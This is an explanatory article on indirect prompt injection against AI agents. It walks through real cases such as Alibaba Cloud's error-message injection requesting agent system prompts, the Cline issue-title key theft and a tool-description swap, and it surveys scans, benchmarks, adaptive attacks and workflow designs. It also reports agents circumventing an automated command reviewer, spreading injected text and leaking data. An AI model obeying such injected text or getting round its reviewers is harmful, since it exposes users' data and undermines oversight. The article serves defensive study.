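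The rule has to apply to every tool. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* points out that Cowork's web search and web fetch tools are not subject to the network settings of its virtual machine. An administrator who sets a tight allow-list there might reasonably believe it covers all the agent's traffic. Such a list can also miss data sent through domain-name lookups. Someone also has to keep the list up to date, as Salesforce's expired domain showed.

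Few products meet all of these conditions, and a company that buys an agent often can't check whether its vendor's product does. But the company can change the order of the agent's work. The purchasing agent could first collect prices and delivery times from the forty websites, without access to the budget ceilings. Ordinary software could then shut off the agent's web access and start a new session to compare the collected prices with the ceilings. Once the agent has access to the ceilings, it can no longer request web pages, and the summary can go to the colleague in finance as plain text.

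This also lets the agent compare prices with the ceilings, which it could not do with a copy of the file that left the ceilings out. A paragraph hidden on the eleventh supplier's page could still enter the second session along with the prices and make that supplier's offer look better than it is, but the supplier would not learn the ceiling.

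## Alibaba Cloud's error messages and other injections found in use

Security researchers staged EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and ShadowLeak to show that such attacks were possible. In December 2026, a developer reported an injection he had encountered in ordinary use. Alibaba Cloud, a large, legitimate Chinese company that rents out computing power and storage, had answered his AI agent's requests with instructions to the agent.

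The developer, who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX, was using the agent to look up virtual machines, databases and bills. It worked through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool, a program that sends typed commands to the company's servers and prints the replies. On the night of 30 November, after about an hour of normal use, calls to several services began to fail. As The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports, some of them returned 7,153 bytes of English text in the format of an error message. The text claimed to come from an "analysis proxy" that needed the agent to identify itself, and it asked for:

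- the computer's login name, and the email address the developer used in Git, a program that records changes to code
- the computer's public internet address and, if it ran in a cloud, the provider, region and machine
- the agent's name and model, which the agent was to look up in local settings and configuration files
- the address of the project's code repository
- the agent's task, its instructions and limits, and the tools it could use

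Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* ("Alibaba's command-line tool sent agents a prompt injection") that the last item covers practically the whole system prompt. In a company's own agent, the system prompt is an internal document. The purchasing agent's instructions, for example, might set out which suppliers the company prefers and how far the agent may negotiate.

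According to Cornelißen, the text also included a threat to keep refusing the agent's requests and a promise of a code that would let later requests through. To get the code, the agent had to resend its original request, with the details attached, to another address on the same Alibaba domain.

Error messages often explain how to fix a failed request, so agents have good reason to take them seriously. Alibaba Cloud presents its command-line tool as suitable for AI agents, which can read the results directly. According to its help page *ai mode*, versions 3.5.0 and later can give agents the cause of an error and the next step to take. The text in this case appeared with version 3.3.4, which is too old for that feature, but it had the same form. An agent that ignored every suggestion in an error message would be safer, but it would give up on many jobs it could have finished.

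### How the developer traced the text

A tampered copy of the tool or someone intercepting the connection could have produced the same text, so the developer repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate, the digital proof that a server belongs to the domain it claims. The certificate was valid for Alibaba's domain. His Mac also had no extra certificate installed that would have let an interceptor rewrite the traffic.

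He then got the same response with a different program, but only when the request carried the official tool's exact identifying string. When he changed the string slightly, the server returned ordinary errors. Cornelißen adds that the server sent the response even when the request had no access key, the code that ties a request to a customer's account.

These checks suggested that Alibaba's servers were the source, but they were run on only one person's computer, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. Alibaba Cloud confirmed the source on 2 December in a statement on the Chinese platform Weibo. It said that frequent calls through an AI agent had triggered an anti-abuse policy, under which it blocked the requests and asked for details of the agent's environment. The company said it did this to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use, and would use the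 details only for security. It promised to take such measures in future only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop returning them as prompts.

The explanation is incomplete, because a single request with the right identifying string was enough to trigger the response. The Hacker News suggests that the earlier hour of heavy use may have left some trace tied to the developer's setup, which would fit the other user's failure to reproduce the response. But no access key was needed, so the trace would have to be tied to something other than his account, perhaps his IP address.

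Cornelißen also reports that the same text, with the same error code, had appeared elsewhere about 40 minutes before the developer's calls began to fail. James Kettle, a researcher at the security firm PortSwigger, published it after a website he was testing had sent it to his AI testing tool. The website was part of a private bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws. The two incidents may have a common origin, but nobody has confirmed this.

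No agent is known to have complied. The developer supplied none of the information and never contacted the address in the text. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether other users sent it data, and it has not published a security notice or publicly confirmed that the promised change is in place.

### Why a genuine sender is not enough

A valid certificate shows that a reply came from the right server and that nobody altered it on the way. Here it proved that Alibaba had sent the instructions, but not that the developer had agreed to let Alibaba read his Git settings or his agent's instructions. A genuine server can also pass on text that its owner did not write, as in ForcedLeak, where the instructions sat in a record on Salesforce's own servers.

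Restricting where the agent could send data would have done little in this case, because the agent was meant to send it back to Alibaba's own domain, which any allow-list for this job has to include. The data was also meant to go in the body of the request, so checking web addresses for customer data would have found nothing.

Cornelißen argues that the software around the model should let an agent read files and open connections only when the user's task requires it, never because of instructions in a tool's output. An agent listing virtual machines doesn't need to open its own configuration files, so this rule would have blocked much of what Alibaba wanted. It would not have protected the agent's task and instructions, which were already in its context. Labelling tool output as untrusted is a weaker defence. Cornelißen cites ARTEX, a framework for testing security with AI agents, in which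 the model carried out an injected command despite such labels.

A legitimate supplier also has advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks. The agent calls its service on purpose and needs the answer to continue, so the supplier doesn't have to get a page into the search results or hide text from visitors. It can pick out agents by the identifying string in their requests, and a change on its servers can reach many customers at once. It may have an ordinary commercial motive. Alibaba said it wanted to stop abuse, and another company might want to know which competing products a customer uses.

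A supplier can also change its text after the customer has approved the service. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs, in which a user connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp tool and to another tool that supposedly provided a random fact each day. The fact tool's server then changed the description that tells the agent how to use the tool. The new description made the agent send the user's WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number through the genuine WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved.

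### When the supplier wants a sale

A supplier can also profit from a customer's private data without receiving any of it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by a seller who controls only the text attached to its own product. The seller can't see the user's data, change the facts about any product or give the agent new permissions. In that text, the seller writes one set of general directions in advance for all users, instructing the agent to keep the product in focus, connect it with what the agent knows about the user, and offer help with the next step, such as a setup checklist.

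The researchers tested this on 144 made-up decisions in areas such as shopping, travel and software. Each decision gave a user with particular requirements and preferences three options. The promoted product always met the user's core requirements, but it was better than the alternatives in a third of the decisions, comparable in another third, and worse in quality and cost in the rest. GPT-5 acted as the assistant in three existing test environments for agents that make unprompted suggestions. Six language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played the users. Each combination of environment and user model ran all 144 decisions twice, once with neutral text from the seller and once with the injected directions.

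An attack counted as successful only if the simulated user explicitly chose the product; a recommendation alone did not count. The injected directions raised the rate of such choices in all 18 combinations. Averaged over the user models, the rate rose by 77.4 percentage points in the environment where the agent could read the user's notes, and by 47.0 and 33.7 points in the other two. When Wang and colleagues replayed the decisions with parts of the proposals changed, linking the product correctly to the user's own circumstances mattered more than adding detail.

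Language models may be easier to persuade than people, so the figures don't measure how many real buyers would agree. The researchers also ran each decision only once per condition, and GPT-5 dates from 2025. Still, a consistent rise across 18 combinations is unlikely to be due to chance.

The experiment measured whether choices were steered and involved no leak, but it is relevant to the purchasing agent. Even in a separate session without web access, text from the eleventh supplier's website could lead the agent to tell the buyer that the offer fits comfortably within the budget. The agent would then be using confidential data on the supplier's behalf, and limiting where it may send data would not prevent this. Asking the buyer to approve the purchase would add little protection, because the supplier has influenced the agent that prepares the decision.

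### How much injected text is on the web

Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This portion covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, then reviewed the 27,860 matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials, news articles and the like.

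There were 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. Searches of Censys and Shodan, which index internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387. Copies of 54 templates made up 95% of them. The most common template told the model to return random numbers.

Site operators had placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections themselves, more than half of them in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page and visitors normally don't see. Another 17.6% were in material that others had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% were in comments and similar user posts. Much of this text, like Alibaba's, is a defence against bots. Khodayari and Acharya counted roughly 4,000 texts meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 meant to identify AI bots and 1,500 meant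 to improve or damage a reputation. Stealing data is not among the main aims they report, although their search phrases included requests for a model to reveal its context.

A separate scan also found that most of the text that websites address to AI agents is harmless. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined 217 million web responses and found 7,959 sites with headers addressed to AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. Signals Corps, the security firm behind the scan, also read llms.txt files, which give guidance to language models, from 113,457 sites and found two more injection attempts.

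Khodayari and Acharya also tested whether the injections they had found still worked, running 5,200 trials in which 13 models were asked to summarise pages. Smaller models followed the injections in up to 8% of trials when the page arrived as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1%. Structure helps because it marks a sentence as part of a header or a comment, for example, rather than the article. Software that strips a page down to bare text before passing it to an agent removes this information.

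These counts are probably too low. A search for familiar phrases would tend to miss a text like EchoLeak's, which read as an ordinary request to a colleague. It would also miss text that only certain visitors receive, as in the Alibaba case and Paul's attack on Claude. The measured success rates are probably too low as well, because this kind of search favors blunt commands, which models resist best. Neither scan covered email, web forms or customer records, where the Copilot and Salesforce attacks began.

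Security companies see some of that other traffic. According to a July 2026 Check Point report quoted by SmarterArticles, detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of all the prompts the company observed. That is over a thousand times the share of web pages that Khodayari and Acharya found to contain injections, so the two figures clearly measure different things. Detections can include false alarms and companies' tests of their own agents, and improvements to a detector can also raise the count. The rise may well be real, but it doesn't show how many attacks succeeded.

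### Attempted and confirmed thefts

Some of the injected text found on the web is clearly criminal. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. An attacker can use stolen money at once, but needs to find a buyer or some other use for stolen documents.

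The case closest to a confirmed theft involves Cline, an open-source programming assistant. In December 2025, its developers set up an AI agent to sort the issues (problem reports and requests) that anyone can file on the project's GitHub page. According to adnanthekhan's *Clinejection*, the agent had broad privileges, and until 9 February 2026 anyone with a GitHub account could exploit it through an injection.

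*一个 GitHub Issue 标题如何让 4000 台电脑沦陷?* ("How did one GitHub issue title compromise 4,000 computers?"), a blog post that retells another account, reports an attack in which instructions in an issue's title led to the theft of the key for publishing new versions of Cline. On 17 February the attacker released a version that also installed OpenClaw, an AI agent with extensive access to the computer it runs on. It was installed about 4,000 times in the eight hours before it was taken down. Going by the post's dates, the stolen key still worked eight days after the flaw was removed.

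The post links the danger to a serious flaw in OpenClaw that let outsiders take control. But the flaw it describes affects versions before 2026.1.29, and the malicious release installed the latest version, so those computers may not have been exposed to it. If the account is right, injected text led to a real theft, but the attacker took a key, not internal documents.

Neither these sources nor the reports on the Copilot flaws describe a confirmed theft of a company's internal documents through text an agent retrieved.

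One possible reason is that simple attacks on strong models rarely work. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a developer who invited the public to email his assistant and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the file never leaked. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few lines of security rules. Some senders impersonated administrators or invented emergencies, and several emails were in languages other than English.

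The contest was harder for attackers than an ordinary office would be. The assistant had orders not to reply to emails, so attackers got little feedback for improving their next attempt. They were also asking for a file of secrets, which is an easy request to recognise. After about 500 emails, the assistant noted in its memory that this looked like a coordinated security exercise. Irarrázaval found that obvious attacks early in a batch made it suspicious of later messages, and so began processing each email in a fresh context.

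Another possible reason is that nobody has noticed the thefts. The victim sees a normal answer, and the data may leave from the vendor's servers, as in ShadowLeak. Companies can at least check the agents whose records they control. For the Alibaba case, Cornelißen recommends searching agent transcripts, command histories and network logs from late November onwards for the error message's distinctive wording. If it appears, the next step is to check whether the agent then opened its configuration files or sent anything to the address in the text.

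## Training models and filters to resist injected instructions

Limits on where an agent can send data only help once the agent is following an injected instruction, so developers also try to stop injections earlier. They train models to rank instructions by source and run classifiers, like Microsoft's for Copilot, to screen incoming text. In some developers' tests, attack success rates are now below 1%, but people disagree about whether that is low enough for an agent that holds confidential documents.

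### Training a model to rank its sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, set out the basic method, which is to train a model to rank the operator's instructions highest, then the user's, then whatever the tools return. The researchers generated two kinds of training example. In one, the lower-ranked text fits the higher-ranked instructions, as when a user asks a customer-service assistant to answer in Spanish, and the model learns to comply. In the other, the two conflict, and the model learns to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. The researchers treated all instructions in web pages and other tool results as conflicting.

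For the purchasing agent, the input in such an example might be a supplier's page that contains a planted request, and the target output might be the table row the model would have written from the same page without the request. After training on many such examples, the model should copy the delivery times and ignore the request.

For more recent training, OpenAI has built a model called GPT-Red that writes the attacks, so people don't have to think of them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI then uses GPT-Red's attacks to train the models it plans to release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, this training also has to preserve the model's ability to do legitimate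 work. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by ignoring everything its tools return.

Resistance trained into a model works in every tool and product that uses it, with no setup by the customer. But training produces only a tendency to resist, not a rule enforced by software. If Ye and colleagues are right that models judge who is speaking by how the text sounds, an attacker can look for wording that sounds like a trusted speaker. Willison describes a 2025 attack by Zenity Labs on the programming tool Cursor, in which a support ticket asked for a "rotten apple" hidden in the code. The ticket defined an apple as a long string starting with certain characters, the same ones that begin a common type of access token. Models often refuse to steal keys, but this request didn't mention any. The checksum page in *The Framing Gap* used the same trick.

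### Screening text before the model reads it

A classifier scores each incoming email, page or file for how likely it is to contain an injection. If the score passes a threshold, the software can drop the text, cut out the suspicious part or warn the user. An injection that is removed does no harm because it never reaches the main model. The operator can also update the classifier without retraining the main model.

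A classifier's threshold is hard to set because injections are rare. Khodayari and Acharya found them on about one web page in 124,000. At that rate, a classifier that caught 95% of injections and wrongly flagged 1% of clean pages would flag about 1,300 clean pages for every injection it caught. An operator who gets that many false alarms will probably raise the threshold, which lets more injections through. Injections may be more common in a company's incoming email than on the web, which would mean fewer false alarms per injection caught, but emailed injections can read like ordinary office mail, as EchoLeak's did.

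A classifier that receives only the incoming text also has no information about the user's task. A request to send the updated figures to a certain address is routine in an email from the company's auditor but suspicious on a supplier's website. Because the classifier has to process all incoming text, operators tend to use a small, cheap model, which may fail to decode a cipher or a rare language that the main model reads easily.

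Some systems also screen the agent's actions. In Codex, a feature called Auto-review has a second model judge certain commands before they run outside the sandbox. This safeguard depends on the agent accepting the verdict. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured review.

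Neither training nor screening protects the software around the model. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) points to two flaws that Microsoft disclosed in May 2026 in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building agents. An injection could run unauthorised code because of how the toolkit turned the model's output into tool calls.

### AgentDojo and attacks that stay the same

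Developers need a common test to compare these defences, and for some time researchers mostly used AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024. It puts an agent into simulated settings, including an office with email and a calendar, a bank and a travel service. It combines 97 user tasks with planted instructions to make 629 security tests. The benchmark measures how often the injection achieves its goal and how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack. Task completion matters because an agent could avoid injections by refusing to read email, but it would then be useless to its user.

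AgentDojo's ready-made attacks have been public since 2024, so developers can train models against them, and the attacks probably no longer distinguish well between the leading models. OpenAI has dropped two of its own older injection tests because nearly all recent models scored close to the maximum. *FrontierBreach*, a newer benchmark from the security firm PromptArmor, criticizes existing tests in general for the same reason. PromptArmor has a rival product to promote, but OpenAI had no obvious reason to drop tests on which its models did well. AgentDojo's simulated settings are still useful to anyone who writes new attacks for them.

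### What happens when the attacker adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks (requests worded to get a model to break its own safety rules). Some defences only changed the prompt, for example by marking outside text or repeating the user's request after it. Others involved training the model, screening its input with a classifier, or hiding a check in the prompt that an attacker wasn't supposed to know about. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

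Those low rates came largely from fixed sets of attacks written before the defence existed. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which they revised against each defence in a loop:

1. Propose a batch of candidate attacks.
2. Run them against the defended model and score how close each one came to working.
3. Keep the best.
4. Use them to propose the next batch, and repeat.

"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 defences using several automated ways of refining attacks. One used the model's internal values to calculate which tokens to change, another trained an attacking model by rewarding its successes, and another had a language model rewrite the most promising attempts. More than 500 people also attacked the defences by hand in a contest. The success rate rose above 90% against most of the defences.

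This is strong evidence that a low score against old attacks is a poor guide to performance against new ones, but it doesn't mean that a real attacker would succeed 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues could retry as often as their budget allowed and see the result of each attempt, and some of their methods needed access to the model's internals. Someone who emails a Copilot user has no such access and may never learn whether Copilot retrieved the email. But attackers can often buy the same product and practise on their own account, as Cato's researchers did with a group of AI agents.

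*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a lower success rate for the public competition, in which 464 participants attacked commercial models. They made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded.

Even with adaptive attacks, a score can be hard to interpret, because the model, its instructions or a filter may have stopped a failed attack. In *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, Salbego (2026) draws on a study of 14 models and proposes a method that uses adaptive attacks and isolates one variable at a time.

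### Results for current models

OpenAI's main test uses attacks generated by GPT-Red. TechRepublic reports that 3.77% of the indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the operator. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports that 0.21% of the indirect attacks succeeded. Gray Swan, a security firm, also tested Astra for OpenAI with 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests earlier in the year. The attacks covered coding, using tools and operating a computer, and their aims included stealing data. With Astra's safeguards on, an attack succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

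PromptArmor built FrontierBreach from realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and added attacks modelled on those it had found in real products. The results cover 22 models, including Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. Injected instructions failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment, even without safeguards, but often worked when the agent operated a computer through its screen.

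| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 1 | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 1 | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | FrontierBreach | 5 | 2.4% (±2.2) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | FrontierBreach | 5 | 4.3% (±2.9) |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierBreach | 5 | 7.6% (±3.8) |
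| Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierBreach | 5 | 10.0% (±4.2) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | FrontierBreach | 5 | 33.3% (±6.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards | Anthropic, operating a computer | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards | Anthropic, operating a computer | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with safeguards | Anthropic, operating a computer | 200 | 57.1% |

Rates from different tests are not comparable. In FrontierBreach, the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 is well inside the margins of error, though Gemini 4 Carbon seems more resistant than Fable 5.2. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the GPT-6 Astra result is for its previous model.

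Attacks' success rate fell between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on all three tests that include both models, but by very different amounts. It fell by a factor of 18 on OpenAI's own test, about three on Gray Swan's and about four on FrontierBreach. Part of the difference comes from counting several attempts together. Another likely reason is that GPT-Red supplied attacks for both the training and OpenAI's test, so OpenAI's figure partly measures how well Astra has learned to resist that one attacker. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had kept out of training, but it describes no such split for injections.

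Gray Swan's figure may underestimate the risk from a determined attacker. Its 1,810 attacks came from contests held before Astra's release, so nobody had revised them to work against Astra.

Anthropic's models have also improved by its own measurements. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, released in June 2026 with the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm that reviewed the system card, found that adaptive attacks on Fable 5 as a coding agent succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Yet in February, the older Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of 0% in a coding environment. Anthropic's test has most likely become harder since then, so scores from different system cards are a poor guide to progress.

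Smaller and cheaper models can be much less resistant to injected instructions, so a company that switches models to save money may lose much of its protection. Cross, using a research blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks and GPT-6 Luna 95.80%. If the test was the same as Astra's, about 14 times as many attacks succeeded against Sol as against Astra, and 20 times as many against Luna. On FrontierBreach, attacks succeeded in 50.0% of cases against Kimi K3.1 Pro, a recent Chinese model, compared with 31.4% against the earlier Kimi K3. The rate for xAI's models fell from 91.4% with Grok 4.5 to 33.3% with Grok 4.7.

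Another OpenAI test resembles an injection by a fellow agent. During a browsing task, the agent came across a message board with instructions to do things like disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour. If it based those revisions on how the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, behaved, the comparison is biased towards Astra.

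Agents can also leak data without being attacked, so a model that ignored every injection could still send a document to the wrong person. OpenAI gave its models tasks in simulated workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol exposed data in 14.1% of the relevant runs and Astra in 4.3%. Adding a policy on when to ask the user for approval reduced Sol's rate to 8.8% but left Astra's almost unchanged, at 4.5%.

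### Three hundred attempts at 1%

The calculation for the purchasing agent's weekly runs works for any number of attempts. If each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If each attempt has a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%, chance of succeeding at least once. At Astra's 0.21%, the chance after 300 attempts is about 47%. Reaching 95% would take roughly 1,400 attempts, almost five times as many, but one person with a script can send that many emails.

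Real attempts are rarely independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates the chance of success when some situations are much easier to attack than others. At the extreme, an average success rate of 1% could mean that the attack always works in one situation out of 100 and never in the rest, so someone who tries 300 times in one situation would still have only a 1% chance. The results for Opus 4.6 show a milder version. With a 17.8% chance each time, independent attempts would reach 79% after eight tries, but the test took 200, evidently because attempts almost always failed in some scenarios.

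Earlier attempts can also make the model more alert to later ones, as happened in Irarrázaval's contest. If the 6,000 failed emails there had been independent attempts, they would put the success rate below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. But the assistant ran on Opus 4.6, and 17.8% of first attempts against that model succeeded when it was operating a computer, so the contest's result can't be applied to other attacks or other kinds of agent.

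The formula gives too low a figure when the attacker can see why an attempt failed and improve the next one, because the 300th attempt is then more likely to work than the first. The loop in *The Attacker Moves Second* follows this process systematically.

A successful injection can also lead to attempts on other agents. Cross describes a finding by OpenAI's red team, which tests the company's systems by attacking them. In simulated tool environments, some injections made an agent pursue the attacker's goal and also copy the injected text into its email replies, files and Slack posts. Other agents in the same organization may then read that text in a message from a colleague's agent, which they have more reason to trust than a stranger's website.

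Independence also affects how the damage is spread. Suppose 300 companies use the same agent and each receives one malicious email, with an average success rate of 1%. The expected number of leaks is three whether or not the outcomes are independent. If they are independent, a few companies will probably lose data, but if all the agents respond in the same way to the same email, there is a 99% chance that nobody loses anything and a 1% chance that everybody does. The risk of every company losing data at once is a much bigger concern for the vendor of a widely used assistant than for any single customer.

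### Whether a small rate is good enough

Developers treat falling attack success rates as real protection. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its most robust model against prompt injection, and Anthropic makes a similar comparison between Claude Sonnet 5 and its predecessor. There is a good case for this view, since most attackers don't study one company for weeks. Most of the injections Khodayari and Acharya found online were copies of a few dozen templates, and a well-trained model should resist nearly all of those. A lower success rate also forces a determined attacker to try more times, which gives the defender more chances to notice.

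Willison doesn't accept this as a standard for security, where he says "99% is a failing grade". He argues that if 1% of attacks would work, an attacker will look for one that does. He was responding to an article in The Economist that compared AI developers with Victorian engineers, who built in spare strength because they couldn't be sure how strong their iron was. Willison agrees that models are unpredictable but thinks the analogy fails for security, because the engineers didn't have to plan for an attacker searching for the weakest point in a bridge. He concludes that the only reliable protection is to remove one part of the lethal trifecta.

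The UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form and the software runs it. Programmers can prevent this by keeping commands separate from data, but the centre argues that this isn't possible with a language model. Like OWASP, it advises companies to design systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed.

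The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Developers mostly describe how often attacks work, while Willison and the centre ask what happens when one does. OpenAI doesn't rely on the model alone, since it also built the link check and Lockdown Mode. A rate of 0.21% is probably fine for documents a company could tolerate leaking now and then, such as an internal lunch menu, but not for plans for an unannounced takeover, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

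A trained model and a classifier would probably protect the purchasing agent from a stock injection left in the comments of a supplier's website. The eleventh supplier is harder to defend against because it knows what the agent is looking for, controls a page the agent has to read, and can tell from its own log when a new wording has worked.

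## Six workflow designs that limit what outside text can cause

If the model follows the paragraph hidden on the eleventh supplier's page, whether the company's budget ceilings leak depends on what the rest of the system lets the model do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to arrange an agent's work so that a successful injection does little harm. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings, such as sending out confidential data. The agent's answers must be harmless too, so they can't contain a link that sends data out.

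Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who work at companies and universities including IBM, Google and ETH Zurich, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they run on current kinds of language model. Each pattern therefore limits what the agent can do so that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. The researchers work through ten applications, such as a customer service chatbot and a programming agent. They report no attack tests, so their case rests on reasoning about the designs.

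### Choosing the actions before reading the page

In the action-selector pattern, the model turns the user's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. The purchasing agent's set might include "update delivery times" and "email the table to finance". If the model picks the first, ordinary software opens the forty pages and copies the figures into the table. No model reads the hidden paragraph, so the most the supplier can do is publish a false delivery time.

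But the company now needs software that can find a delivery time on forty differently built websites, and it probably bought an agent to avoid writing such software. The pattern suits simpler uses, such as a chatbot that directs customers to the right settings page.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent can read results but must first commit to a list of actions. Before opening any website, the purchasing agent would plan to open the forty addresses in the supplier file and then email the colleague in finance. Software runs these steps and refuses any others. The hidden paragraph still enters the context, but it can't cause an extra request to the supplier's server. The agent also can't change course. If a supplier has moved its delivery times to another page, the agent can't open that page because the plan has no step for it.

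The plan has to fix the inputs of each step as well as the tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that commits to two ordinary commands, one to find files and one to move them. Injected text could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. Likewise, a purchasing plan that said "open a web page" without giving the address would allow the original theft.

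Some inputs can't be fixed in advance, and the text of an email is an important one. In another of the researchers' examples, a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to their boss. The assistant plans to read the calendar and then email the boss, so it writes the message after reading the calendar. An injection in a calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can change anything in the message, and could make it say that an important meeting is off.

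The same weakness can leak data. Suppose the buyer also wants the purchasing agent to email any supplier whose website gives no delivery time. The plan then has to allow for an email to the eleventh supplier. That supplier can leave the delivery time off its page and use the hidden paragraph to request the budget ceiling as a "reference number". The agent would follow its plan exactly and still give the ceiling away. An attacker can also have the data encoded in invisible characters. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) also notes that sensitive data can leak through a tool's inputs even when every call matches what the user wanted.

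### Separating the model that reads from the tools

The map-reduce pattern, named after a method of splitting large computations across many machines, uses a separate copy of the model to read each supplier's page. Each copy has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as a number of days and a choice from a list of known certifications. Software checks the format and merges the forty answers. The copy that reads the eleventh page may well follow the instructions in the hidden paragraph, but it cannot see the budget ceilings or send them anywhere, so it can only return false values for its own row.

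If the copies could answer in free text and another model merged their answers, an injection could pass from a copy to the merging model. The strict format prevents this, but it also discards information. A page might list a delivery time of ten days, or three weeks for orders under 500 units, while the table has room for only one number. The company can add a column for such exceptions only if someone anticipates them.

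The dual-model pattern, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues credit to Willison, handles less predictable text. One model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads outside text. A second, quarantined model reads the text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers under names, and the planning model uses only the names. For example, if the eleventh supplier's delivery time is stored as TIME-11, the planning model can write an email containing TIME-11, and the software fills in the value just before sending.

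The hidden paragraph can make TIME-11 contain anything, including an image address or a request to approve the supplier. The email delivers this to the colleague in finance and to any AI assistant that reads the colleague's mail. If the quarantined model also received the budget ceiling, to compare it with the price on the page, the ceiling could end up in its answer. The design also limits the agent's judgement, because the model that chooses the next step can't read the page. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises systems that build in this split for being rigid.

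In the code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a whole program before it reads any outside text. The program can repeat steps, test conditions, call tools and hand text to a quarantined model. The research system CaMeL works this way. For the purchasing agent, the program can do the price comparison that is risky for a quarantined model. The quarantined model returns the price as a number, and ordinary code checks whether it is below the ceiling, so no model has both the page and the ceiling in its context.

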